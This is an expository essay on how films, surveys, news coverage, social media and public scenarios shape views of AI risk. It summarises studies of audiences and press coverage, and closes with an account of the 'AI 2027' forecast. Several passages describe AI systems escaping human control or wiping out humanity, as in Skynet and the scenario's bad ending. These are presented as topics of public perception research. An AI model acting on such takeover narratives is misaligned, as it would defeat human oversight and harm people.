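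Audiences seem to remember the robots better than these reasons. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. In *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, Polish respondents who had to give an example of AI most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer or a self-driving car. Fiction may not be the only cause, because real robots also appear in factories, shops and the news.

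### Present harms on screen

Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about killer robots with guns and overlook biased algorithms. Their list of eight hopes and fears suggests that storytellers overlook biased algorithms too. Job loss is the only one of the main present harms with an obvious place on the list, and none of the eight items is about biased decisions or disinformation.

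Some fiction deals with harms that already exist. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a British anthology series about technology, a streaming company turns a woman's private life into a drama with a computer-generated film star in the lead role. The woman finds that she agreed to this in the terms and conditions. The story raises much the same issue as Bender's complaint about the theft of data and creative work. In another episode, a bereaved woman talks to a program that imitates her dead partner from the messages he left, and companies now sell similar services. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) includes *Minority Report* among the films that people can use to explore AI's effects on society. In the film, police arrest people for murders that human psychics predict they will commit. Real police forces have similarly tried to predict crime, using software.

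A biased hiring program is harder to film because it has no body and an applicant may never learn that it rejected her. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier American survey in which respondents thought AI was unlikely to cause bias in criminal justice within ten years, when it was already doing so. The difficulty of showing such harm on film may help explain this result, but people also tend not to notice AI that works in the background, whatever they watch.

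People can still think about these harms after watching a robot apocalypse. Nader and colleagues held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, showed them clips from *Terminator 2* and other films, and asked whether such events were a real worry. The participants brought up bias, privacy and surveillance more often than doomsday. Many of them were studying computer science or film, so they may have been better than most audiences at separating the plot from the technology.

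### How a story could change a belief

According to cultivation theory, people who see the same portrayals on screen for years come to think the world resembles those portrayals. George Gerbner developed the theory in the 1970s, mainly to study violence on television, and found that heavy viewers thought the world more dangerous than light viewers did. Later researchers applied it to single genres, since someone who watches a lot of television may still see little fiction about AI. They also distinguish first-order effects, which are changes in factual estimates, such as when a technology will arrive, from second-order effects, which are changes in attitudes, such as fear of that technology.

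Narrative transportation means becoming so absorbed in a story that one loses track of one's surroundings. A single film or book can produce it. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that readers who were more absorbed in a story were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted it and to think well of its main character. One explanation is that absorbed readers are less inclined to argue with what they read.

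Neither theory requires audiences to believe everything they see. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes research in which people used films and magazines selectively and critically to think about genetics, and stayed aware of which parts were fiction.

Cultivation is hard to test by asking people what they watch and what they believe. If science fiction fans fear AI more than other people do, the films may have frightened them, or people who already find dangerous machines fascinating may choose those films. Something else, such as age or an interest in technology, could also explain both the viewing and the fear. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald examined Gerbner's own subject, television and the fear of crime. They found that people in Toronto who watched more television were more afraid of crime, but largely because people in high-crime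 neighbourhoods both watched more television and were more afraid.

Researchers can statistically adjust for traits they have measured, such as age and education, but not for unmeasured tastes. Following the same people over time helps, because it shows whether viewing comes before a change of opinion. Assigning people to films at random is better still, but few people would let researchers control their viewing for years, so experiments can hardly test cultivation as Gerbner described it.

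### What viewers told the surveys

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and weighted the answers to represent the population. They asked those who had heard of AI whether they had come across each of the eight ideas in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it was likely to come true.

| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
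|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

Almost twice as many people thought an uprising likely as unlikely. But they saw only a statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, with no mention of robots or malice. Respondents who agreed could have been thinking of Skynet or of an argument like Hinton's.

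The survey also can't show that these opinions came from fiction, because Cave and colleagues didn't ask people what they had watched. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and just two named *The Terminator*. People in lower social grades were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea (39%) than those in higher grades (47%), which surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with the Terminator robot.

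Nader and colleagues asked about films directly in a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States. About half said AI could replace human jobs, while 19% said it could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could take jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

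Among respondents who rated each title, 57% thought *Black Mirror* portrayed AI realistically and 54% thought *Her* did, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*.

Nader and colleagues put more weight on whether people thought entertainment in general depicted AI realistically. Of the 455 who thought it did, 24% said AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of the 175 who thought it didn't. The researchers report a statistically significant relationship, but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. Even a larger gap would be ambiguous, since people who already expect a takeover have reason to call a film about one realistic. The people who found entertainment realistic were less likely to say AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) and more optimistic about its future, though one would expect them to be gloomier if films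 about killer robots had persuaded them.

The best survey evidence comes from *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked in March what first came to mind when they thought about AI, about 11% mentioned science fiction, most often Skynet or the Terminator. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but they were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, people who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

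Science fiction viewing alone didn't predict how support for AI changed between the two rounds. It did so only in combination with two other habits, following technology news and talking about technology. On a support scale from 0 to 4, the estimated difference for each step up in viewing was:

0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

Here *news* and *talk* run from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Each step up in viewing therefore went with 0.20 points more support for someone who followed the news nearly every day but rarely talked about technology, and 0.25 points less for someone who talked about it nearly every day but rarely followed the news. The two habits almost cancelled out in people who had both.

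Brewer and colleagues had expected the link with news because coverage at the time was mostly favourable and might encourage people to think of the friendlier machines in films. They had made no prediction about conversation, but noted that people discussing other technologies had used films to illustrate the dangers. Together, the combinations of habits explained less than 1% of the differences in later support, so any influence the films had was small.

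Science fiction fans can also be unusually keen on technologies that the genre portrays as horrible. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, frequent viewers were more supportive of copying human minds into computers, although *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds being imprisoned and tortured. Viewers who became more absorbed in science fiction were also more supportive of making other planets habitable. A frightening film might make a technology seem possible, and therefore exciting. But people who already like the idea of living on Mars probably watch more science fiction, and the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show which came first.

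The newer *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) treats news and entertainment as separate influences on how people view artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. Its subtitle describes their "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways". The distinction matters because someone could learn from the news when experts expect such a machine and from films how to feel about it. But the study concerns associations between people's media habits and their outlooks, so the problem of taste applies to it too.

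### Killer robots and a friendly one

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether film villains affect opinion on a real policy. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person deciding to, call them "killer robots". Opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. Carpenter and Young surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they describe in Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also varied the order of the questions, asking half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen and then about the weapons, and the other half about the weapons first.

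Neither change made a significant difference on average. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Their opposition was even stronger when the questions about films came first, but only among the most devoted fans.

Carpenter and Young randomly chose which respondents would think about films first, but they could not randomly assign people to spend years watching them, so the fans' greater opposition could reflect their taste or their politics. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence that the films matter to fans, since it suggests that fans draw on them when reminded of them. But a result that appears only in a small part of the sample is also more likely to be a fluke. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words, and Carpenter and Young conclude that most Americans who oppose these weapons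 are worried about the weapons themselves.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he has invented a time machine, and contains no robots. Afterwards the students answered questions about robots that care for old people, and answered most of them again about two weeks later.

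Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a robot like the one in the film would do, by one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one, with a difference of 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later. The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

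Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect instead. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot (1.00), students with a clearer idea felt that it fitted their principles better (0.38), and those who felt this were more willing to use it (0.79), which multiplies to an indirect effect of 0.30. Only the first step comes from the random assignment. The other two are correlations, which might arise because students who already liked robots scored higher on all three measures. The indirect effect is also larger than the overall difference, so the film may have put some students off in other ways. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also produce aversion.

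The students found both films equally absorbing, and their level of absorption made no difference to the results, so the experiment gives little evidence that transportation was the cause. It also gives no direct evidence about fear of AI, since the robot is likeable. Appel and colleagues accept that a film about a dangerous machine might have worked differently.

### Making warnings vivid or making them sound silly

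One of two opposing claims about AI films is that they help those who warn of catastrophe, because an audience that has seen Skynet can easily imagine a machine out of control. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when examples come readily to mind. A humanities scholar quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thinks books about superintelligence benefit in a similar way, because their vivid stories make the subject "a very easy thing to talk about", which does not mean that superintelligence is the greatest risk.

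The British survey partly fits this claim. The four ideas that most people had heard of were also the four that most people thought likely. But people may hear more about an idea because it is plausible, and Cave and colleagues had worded some of the less familiar ideas in more extreme terms, such as living for ever. The *Robot and Frank* study provides stronger evidence that a film can make a machine easier to picture, because students were randomly assigned to watch it. Yet picturing the machine more clearly did not noticeably change what the students were willing to do, and Brewer's frequent viewers thought about science fiction but did not see AI as more dangerous.

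The opposite claim is that films make warnings easy to dismiss. Eden complains that critics of the catastrophic-risk position attack film plots and sometimes attribute those plots to writers who have rejected them. LeCun does a milder version of this when he calls an AI takeover science fiction. His remark shows that sceptics can make the comparison, but not that it persuades anyone.

There is a little evidence from audiences. In a focus group for *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a member of the public recalled first hearing of AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem part of "a fantasy world". The remark was about AI itself, not warnings about it. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp's team in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastical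 than when it was ordinary. This suggests that people at least partly discount what they learn from science fiction, but it doesn't show whether they also discount an expert who reminds them of it.

Only one of Nader's focus-group participants called a doomsday like the one in *The Terminator* realistic, but this person expected it to look nothing like the film. They thought a system "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" would destroy the world by accident while trying to improve some product. This is close to the argument about indifference, and warning scenarios such as *AI 2027* also try to describe a catastrophe without Skynet.

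To test the dismissal claim properly, researchers would have to give people the same warning with and without a film reference, then ask how likely the danger seemed. An experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, described by Brewer and colleagues, comes fairly close. Participants saw AI presented either as a source of progress or as a danger that could get out of control, with pictures of either helpful robots or villains such as Skynet and Ultron, the AI in an *Avengers* film. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the warning with the villains, the opposite of what one would expect if the pictures had made the warning seem ridiculous. But Bingaman's team measured support for AI, and people can turn against a technology without thinking it any more likely to kill them.

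## How news and social media present the positions

Observers often say that news coverage of AI focuses on doom. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that headlines have been "full of" warnings from doomers for the last few years. The Daily Beast's *Generative AI Isn’t Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster* lists the "Frankenstein monster", in which AI escapes human control, as one of the media's two most common frames, along with "social progress". In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) write that much media attention since early 2023 has focused on extinction, but they also report a count of Swedish opinion articles in which few writers discussed it.

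Researchers check such impressions with content analysis. They collect texts according to a fixed rule, define categories, and have people or software sort the texts into them. Usually two people sort some of the same texts separately to make sure they understand the categories the same way.

Two theories explain why the counts might matter to audiences. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed that news media set the public's agenda, meaning that people come to think an issue is important if the news covers it a lot. Framing theory is about how reporters cover the issue. A story about AI and jobs can present automation as a triumph of engineering or as a threat to clerks, and this choice may affect which causes and remedies readers look for.

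### How often the news mentions extinction

The largest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched an online news database for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related keywords. They kept only articles from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of these, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

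GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks, and it summarized each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand to develop the categories, and the model sorted the rest.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, election disinformation, weaker journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, bias, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
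| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

An article could count under several headings. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six. Economic harms appeared in 25.3% of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risk. Of all 42,853 articles, less than 3% mentioned existential risk.

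GPT-4o was mediocre at sorting the summaries, scoring 0.60 against the researchers' own choices on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their twelve categories because the model handled them too badly, so "fifth of six" ranks only the categories they kept, not all the risks in the news. In those categories, the model found at least 70% of the summaries the researchers had placed there. Even if it missed three in ten of the existential ones and added none by mistake, the true share would be only about 10%.

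The count also gives every mention equal weight. A front-page story about extinction and a passing sentence near the end of a business report each count as one article, though readers are unlikely to remember them equally well.

Newspapers mentioned extinction even less often before ChatGPT. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, 27% mentioned power and regulation, and 25% mentioned bias or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and drawbacks outweighed benefits in 37%. The reporters mostly described AI as an everyday technology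 that did some things well and had disappointed people who expected more.

Warnings are more likely to appear on opinion pages, where people write to argue. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three researchers split up the reading and found that risk was central to the argument in 42 articles, of which 31 dealt with short-term risks and 11 with long-term ones. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of articles on short-term risks grew faster.

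The "long-term" category is misleading in the same way as the phrase "near-term risks". It covers hypothetical and existential dangers, regardless of when the writer expects them. One article in the category accuses AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argues that ChatGPT is only a small step from a machine as capable as a person, so its author apparently didn't think the danger was far off.

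By these counts, warnings of catastrophe did not dominate press coverage, but none of the counts goes beyond October 2024. They predate Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, as well as the hack of Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation in 2026. A count of articles from September 2026 might give very different results.

### More danger in the news after ChatGPT

Few articles are about extinction, yet many people remember the news as alarming, perhaps partly because there is so much coverage of AI. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 842 in the six months after.

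Ryazanov and colleagues used software to mark semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" brings to mind a frame in which the artists are the speakers and the images are the topic. They looked for frames related to danger, deception, weapons and crime in sentences about AI. The share of articles with at least one such frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

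The share rose modestly, but the number of articles that mentioned some danger rose more than sevenfold. Multiplying the share by the monthly average gives about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards, an increase that a regular reader of these sites could have noticed. Some of this growth may be an artefact, because the team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

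The articles also mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times, up from 8.8, which gave danger words more chances to appear. This can't be the whole explanation, because danger frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames in the sentences about AI.

The danger frame can include sentences in which AI isn't the source of the danger, such as a sentence about software that catches fraudsters. Two annotators therefore read 400 of the sentences with this frame, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. This change is much bigger than the one in the headline figure.

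Much of the increase came from fraud and abuse, such as cheating in exams and more convincing scam emails. The rest came largely from vague threats, described in phrases such as "AI risks" without explanation. The share of vague threats roughly doubled, to 28% by one annotator's count and 30.5% by the other's. Such phrases can lead some readers to think of extinction even when the newspaper hasn't mentioned it.

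For the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. They found that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. This is compatible with the low counts for existential risk, because a comparison can recur in a newspaper for years and still appear in a small share of its articles.

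Magalhães and Smit were more struck by what they call "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable and left open only what form it would take. Magalhães thinks journalists served the interests of the big technology companies by doing so. If he is right, the coverage was unhelpful both to people who want to halt AI because it might kill everyone and to people who want to keep it out of schools and police stations now, since both groups need the public to believe that AI can be stopped or restricted.

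### Why the studies disagree

Studies of news coverage disagree partly because they define their terms differently. Bar-Ilan University describes a study in which news outlets around the world wavered between wonder and worry about ChatGPT, but became "apocalyptic" when they wrote about politics. That coverage included warnings of manipulated elections and unstoppable disinformation as well as machines that surpass human intelligence. Allaham's team would have counted the first two as societal risks. The same article could therefore count as doom in one study but not in another.

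The reported share depends just as much on which articles make up the total. The 11 Swedish articles on long-term risk are 15% of all the opinion pieces about AI but 26% of those about risk.

Studies also differ in which parts of the newspaper they examine. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) applies an "AI anxiety" index to 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers. The index is meant to capture the feeling that AI is a sort of alien, autonomous and independent of humans. Editors write headlines to attract attention, so studying them may well give a more frightening picture than studying the articles beneath them. Headlines may also be closer to what people see when they scroll past the news on a phone.

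Which outlets a study samples can reverse its result. In the sample from the three American dailies, benefits dominated 58% of articles in the business-minded *Wall Street Journal*, while costs dominated half the articles in the *Washington Post*. Ryazanov and colleagues left out both the *Post* and the *New York Times* because they wanted free sites that more people read.

Coverage also differs with an outlet's political leaning, at least in the United States. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied coverage in six countries and compared left- and right-leaning outlets in the American sample of 7,893 articles from 69 news sites. They again used GPT-4o, whose coding this time matched the human coding well (0.90). Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles on AI's harms, and left-leaning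 ones in 24.9%.

Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets reported on different kinds of AI bias. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the country's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a facial recognition error that led police to wrongly arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. Two readers could therefore agree that AI bias is a serious problem while having opposite problems in mind.

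When they covered the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones concentrated on failings such as safeguards that users can easily get around. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but no counts. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in those from left-leaning ones (6.8%), but both figures are low and the gap is small. The study adds little independent support because the same three researchers drew both studies' samples from the same database and the same months.

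### Who gets quoted

Reporters at the three American dailies relied heavily on industry sources. Of the 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a company, 134 cited an expert without company ties, 35 cited a politician or official, 32 cited a former company employee, and only 8 cited an activist.

Articles tended to be more positive when their sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion. When every source had a stake, 71% of the articles were mainly about benefits, compared with 12% when none did. Sources with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems. The sources didn't necessarily persuade the reporters, since a reporter who sets out to write about a useful new product will naturally call the people who made it. Some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. Among the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the *New York Times*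 still emphasized costs, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

A few scientists get much of the media attention. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on thirty years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space and women made up only 6% of the experts. A lay reader who tries to count the experts on each side, as Goldman suggests, will find the same few people in most newspapers.

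Until 2023, it was reasonable to expect articles with more quotations from industry to be more optimistic. That year, the heads of the leading companies signed a warning about extinction. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI also referred more often to people in leading positions and to what somebody had said. An article that quotes only Altman and Amodei can now be about catastrophe, and it may still leave out people who speak for those already harmed, as the optimistic articles of 2021 did. Magalhães argues that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and release AI.

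Academics wrote 31 of the 74 Swedish opinion articles, more than any other group, and 8 of the 11 on long-term risk. The academics who wrote about long-term risk were mostly mathematicians, economists, philosophers and neuroscientists, and one mathematician wrote four of the articles. No politician, charity or academic computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. The computer scientists wrote about bias, unreliable systems and jobs.

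This isn't conclusive evidence of what Swedish computer scientists believe, because only those with something to say write to a newspaper. One of the researchers, herself a computer scientist, had co-written two of the articles in the sample, including one whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". She disclosed this, and her colleagues coded both articles.

### Two sides for three positions

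Reporters often cover an expert dispute by quoting someone from each side. They usually can't judge the technical arguments any better than their readers can, and quoting both sides protects them from being accused of favoring one. But if nearly all the experts agree, giving the dissenter equal space misleads the audience, a problem critics call false balance.

The best-known case is climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of articles on global warming published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is natural, although most climate scientists held the first. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler tested how quoting both sides affects people's judgment of expert agreement. He told participants how many experts on a panel had agreed or disagreed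 with various claims, and also showed some of them a comment from each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing claims on which nearly all the experts agreed from claims that divided them, even though they had also seen the numbers.

Researchers are divided over the risk of AI catastrophe, as the AI Impacts surveys showed. An article that quotes both Hinton and LeCun therefore doesn't create the false balance found in many articles on global warming.

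Such an article can still mislead. Neither man speaks for the many researchers who think a catastrophe is possible but worry more about misuse. The story also has room for only two of the three positions. If the question is whether AI will kill everyone, the reporter pairs the person giving the warning with someone who says it won't. That leaves no obvious place for someone who, like Brookings, accepts that extreme risks are possible but wants to deal with bias first. If the reporter puts that person opposite Hinton anyway, readers may mistake a claim about priorities for a denial of the danger.

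Reporters can also set up a clash between people who are answering different questions, as Huang and Hinton were in their dispute over p(doom).

Some scholars of journalism recommend "weight-of-evidence" reporting, in which the reporter also tells the audience where most experts stand. For AI, this would mean reporting survey results along with the exact question asked. The results would help readers judge whether a quoted expert's view is typical, though Koehler's experiment suggests that readers may give the numbers less weight when they also see a memorable pair of quotations.

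### How warnings spread on social media

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some minor accidents cause great alarm while some serious dangers cause hardly any. A signal about a danger begins with an event or a statement and passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, campaigners and friends, who pick out parts of it, interpret them and pass them on. People react by protesting, refusing to buy something or demanding a law, and these reactions also become news. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power and led to stricter rules for the whole industry.

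Stations can also weaken a signal, as when reporters ignore a danger because it is slow or dull. People can amplify a risk without exaggerating it, because the original signal may have been too weak.

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that the image of AI risk there was mostly existential and became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. This image came from experts who took public positions and had little to do with actual disasters.

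In October 2014 Elon Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon, and that December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both were famous, and neither was an AI researcher. A statement is a weaker warning signal than an accident, whoever makes it, because people can only argue about whether to believe the speaker, rather than about how bad the event was.

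The Twitter finding differs sharply from the 27-country count, in which existential risk appeared in only 7% of articles about AI's harms. The dates may explain much of the gap, since reporters between 2022 and 2024 had many deepfakes, scams and lawsuits to cover, most of which did not exist in 2014. A frightening sentence from a famous person is also easy to repost on Twitter, while a newspaper has to fill its pages every day. Neri and Cozman's data end in 2018, so their result describes how the existential image first spread, not what people see on X today. Coxon's post in September 2026 was again a statement by an insider, but this time the audience had also heard about a real incident.

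On social media, experts and the public mostly discuss more ordinary subjects. Hara, Kim and colleagues, in *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, collected 50,487 posts by experts on X, and 36,315 replies from the public, between ChatGPT's release and June 2023. The experts wrote most often about AI in education (22.4%), how to use it (18.4%) and coding (17.6%). The replies were mainly about the models and about education. Extinction was not among the main topics, although the period included both the call for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

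The search terms partly explain this, because posts had to name a product such as ChatGPT or Midjourney, and someone warning about superintelligence need not name one. The team also counted anyone whose profile included the word "scientist", "researcher" or "professor" as an expert. Lawyers were the largest group, at 17.9%, and AI scientists made up 15%. People who think a professor on X has confirmed or dismissed the danger may therefore be relying on someone whose field is law, not AI.

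Hara and colleagues then read 99 of the experts' posts and 901 replies to see what people used them for. The experts mostly shared and organized information, though about one in seven of their posts asked for information. Members of the public reacted, raised new subjects and sometimes corrected the experts. One told an expert who was considering ChatGPT as a co-author that a program can't take responsibility for a paper.

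Experts got more likes when they helped people or passed judgement, and fewer when they corrected an error. If this is generally true, a researcher who points out that a viral claim about AI is too alarming or too reassuring will tend to reach fewer people than the claim did. But the result rests on very few posts, and the team did not adjust for each expert's follower count.

### Linking the news to its readers

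These researchers all counted what journalists and experts published, but the counts don't show whether readers believed it or even noticed it. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) examines both the news media's and the audience's views on ChatGPT in the Netherlands, and links people's exposure to the news with their opinions of ChatGPT. The title raises the question of whether the media are fuelling a moral panic, an outbreak of public alarm out of proportion to the threat.

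In the simplest kind of linkage study, researchers first work out what share of each outlet's articles are, for example, about danger. They then ask people how often they read each outlet and add up the results:

exposure = (days reading A × share of danger in A) + (days reading B × share of danger in B) + …

Suppose danger features in 40% of newspaper A's articles on AI and 10% of newspaper B's. Researchers can score a reader's exposure by multiplying each paper's share by the number of days a week the person reads it, then adding the results. Someone who reads A five days a week and B once scores 2.1, and someone with the opposite habits scores 0.9. If people with higher scores are more worried about AI, even after the researchers adjust for age, education and political views, the coverage may have had an effect. This is better evidence than a link between worry and how much news people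 follow, because it takes account of what the news contained.

A linkage study still has the weakness of the surveys about science fiction, since anxious people may choose the more alarming newspaper. People also misremember what they read, and a subscriber may skip every article about AI. Experiments avoid these problems because researchers decide who reads what. In a University of Zurich experiment, people who had seen apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present threats. But an experiment usually lasts minutes, while a linkage study covers news that people chose for themselves and read for months.

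## Letters, books, scenarios and documentaries written for the public

Since 2025, people who hold these positions have also addressed the public directly through scenarios, books, documentaries and open letters, which give a lay reader far more of the argument than a newspaper quotation can. Web traffic, sales ranks and box-office takings show roughly how many people each work reached, but not how many believed it, because people finish books they disagree with and open web pages without reading them.

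### A forecast with dates

In April 2025 a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do AI research. Each generation helps build the next, and by the end of 2027 the systems far surpass people. The reader then chooses between two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and the machines wipe out humanity around 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and its staff regain control.

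The team's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes" as reasons to take the story seriously. The best known of these successes is a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but he also listed some errors. For example, Kokotajlo had predicted that American limits on chip exports to China would come about a year and a half later than they did.

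A public prediction that comes true is the kind of evidence Goldman recommends. But many people post predictions about AI, and readers tend to hear about the ones that came true. Kokotajlo's post was unusually specific, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its accuracy, though it may explain some.

It is harder to establish how likely the team thought its story was. The summary calls it a "best guess". Eli Lifland, another co-author, told the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was, and that a detailed scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. When they began writing, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought events were as likely to come before as after. At publication, Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

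Lifland's caution about detail follows from probability theory. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is only about 11% likely. Yet people often judge a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario included the event the first group was asked about. Readers of *AI 2027* may similarly find it more believable than a vague warning because of its detail, even though each detail is another thing that could be wrong.

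Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, said that about a million people visited the *AI 2027* web page in the first few weeks and that video versions had millions of views. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media Reactions Criticism* lists appearances on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced his interview with Kokotajlo by asking when Skynet would be fully operational. Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat that he had read the paper.

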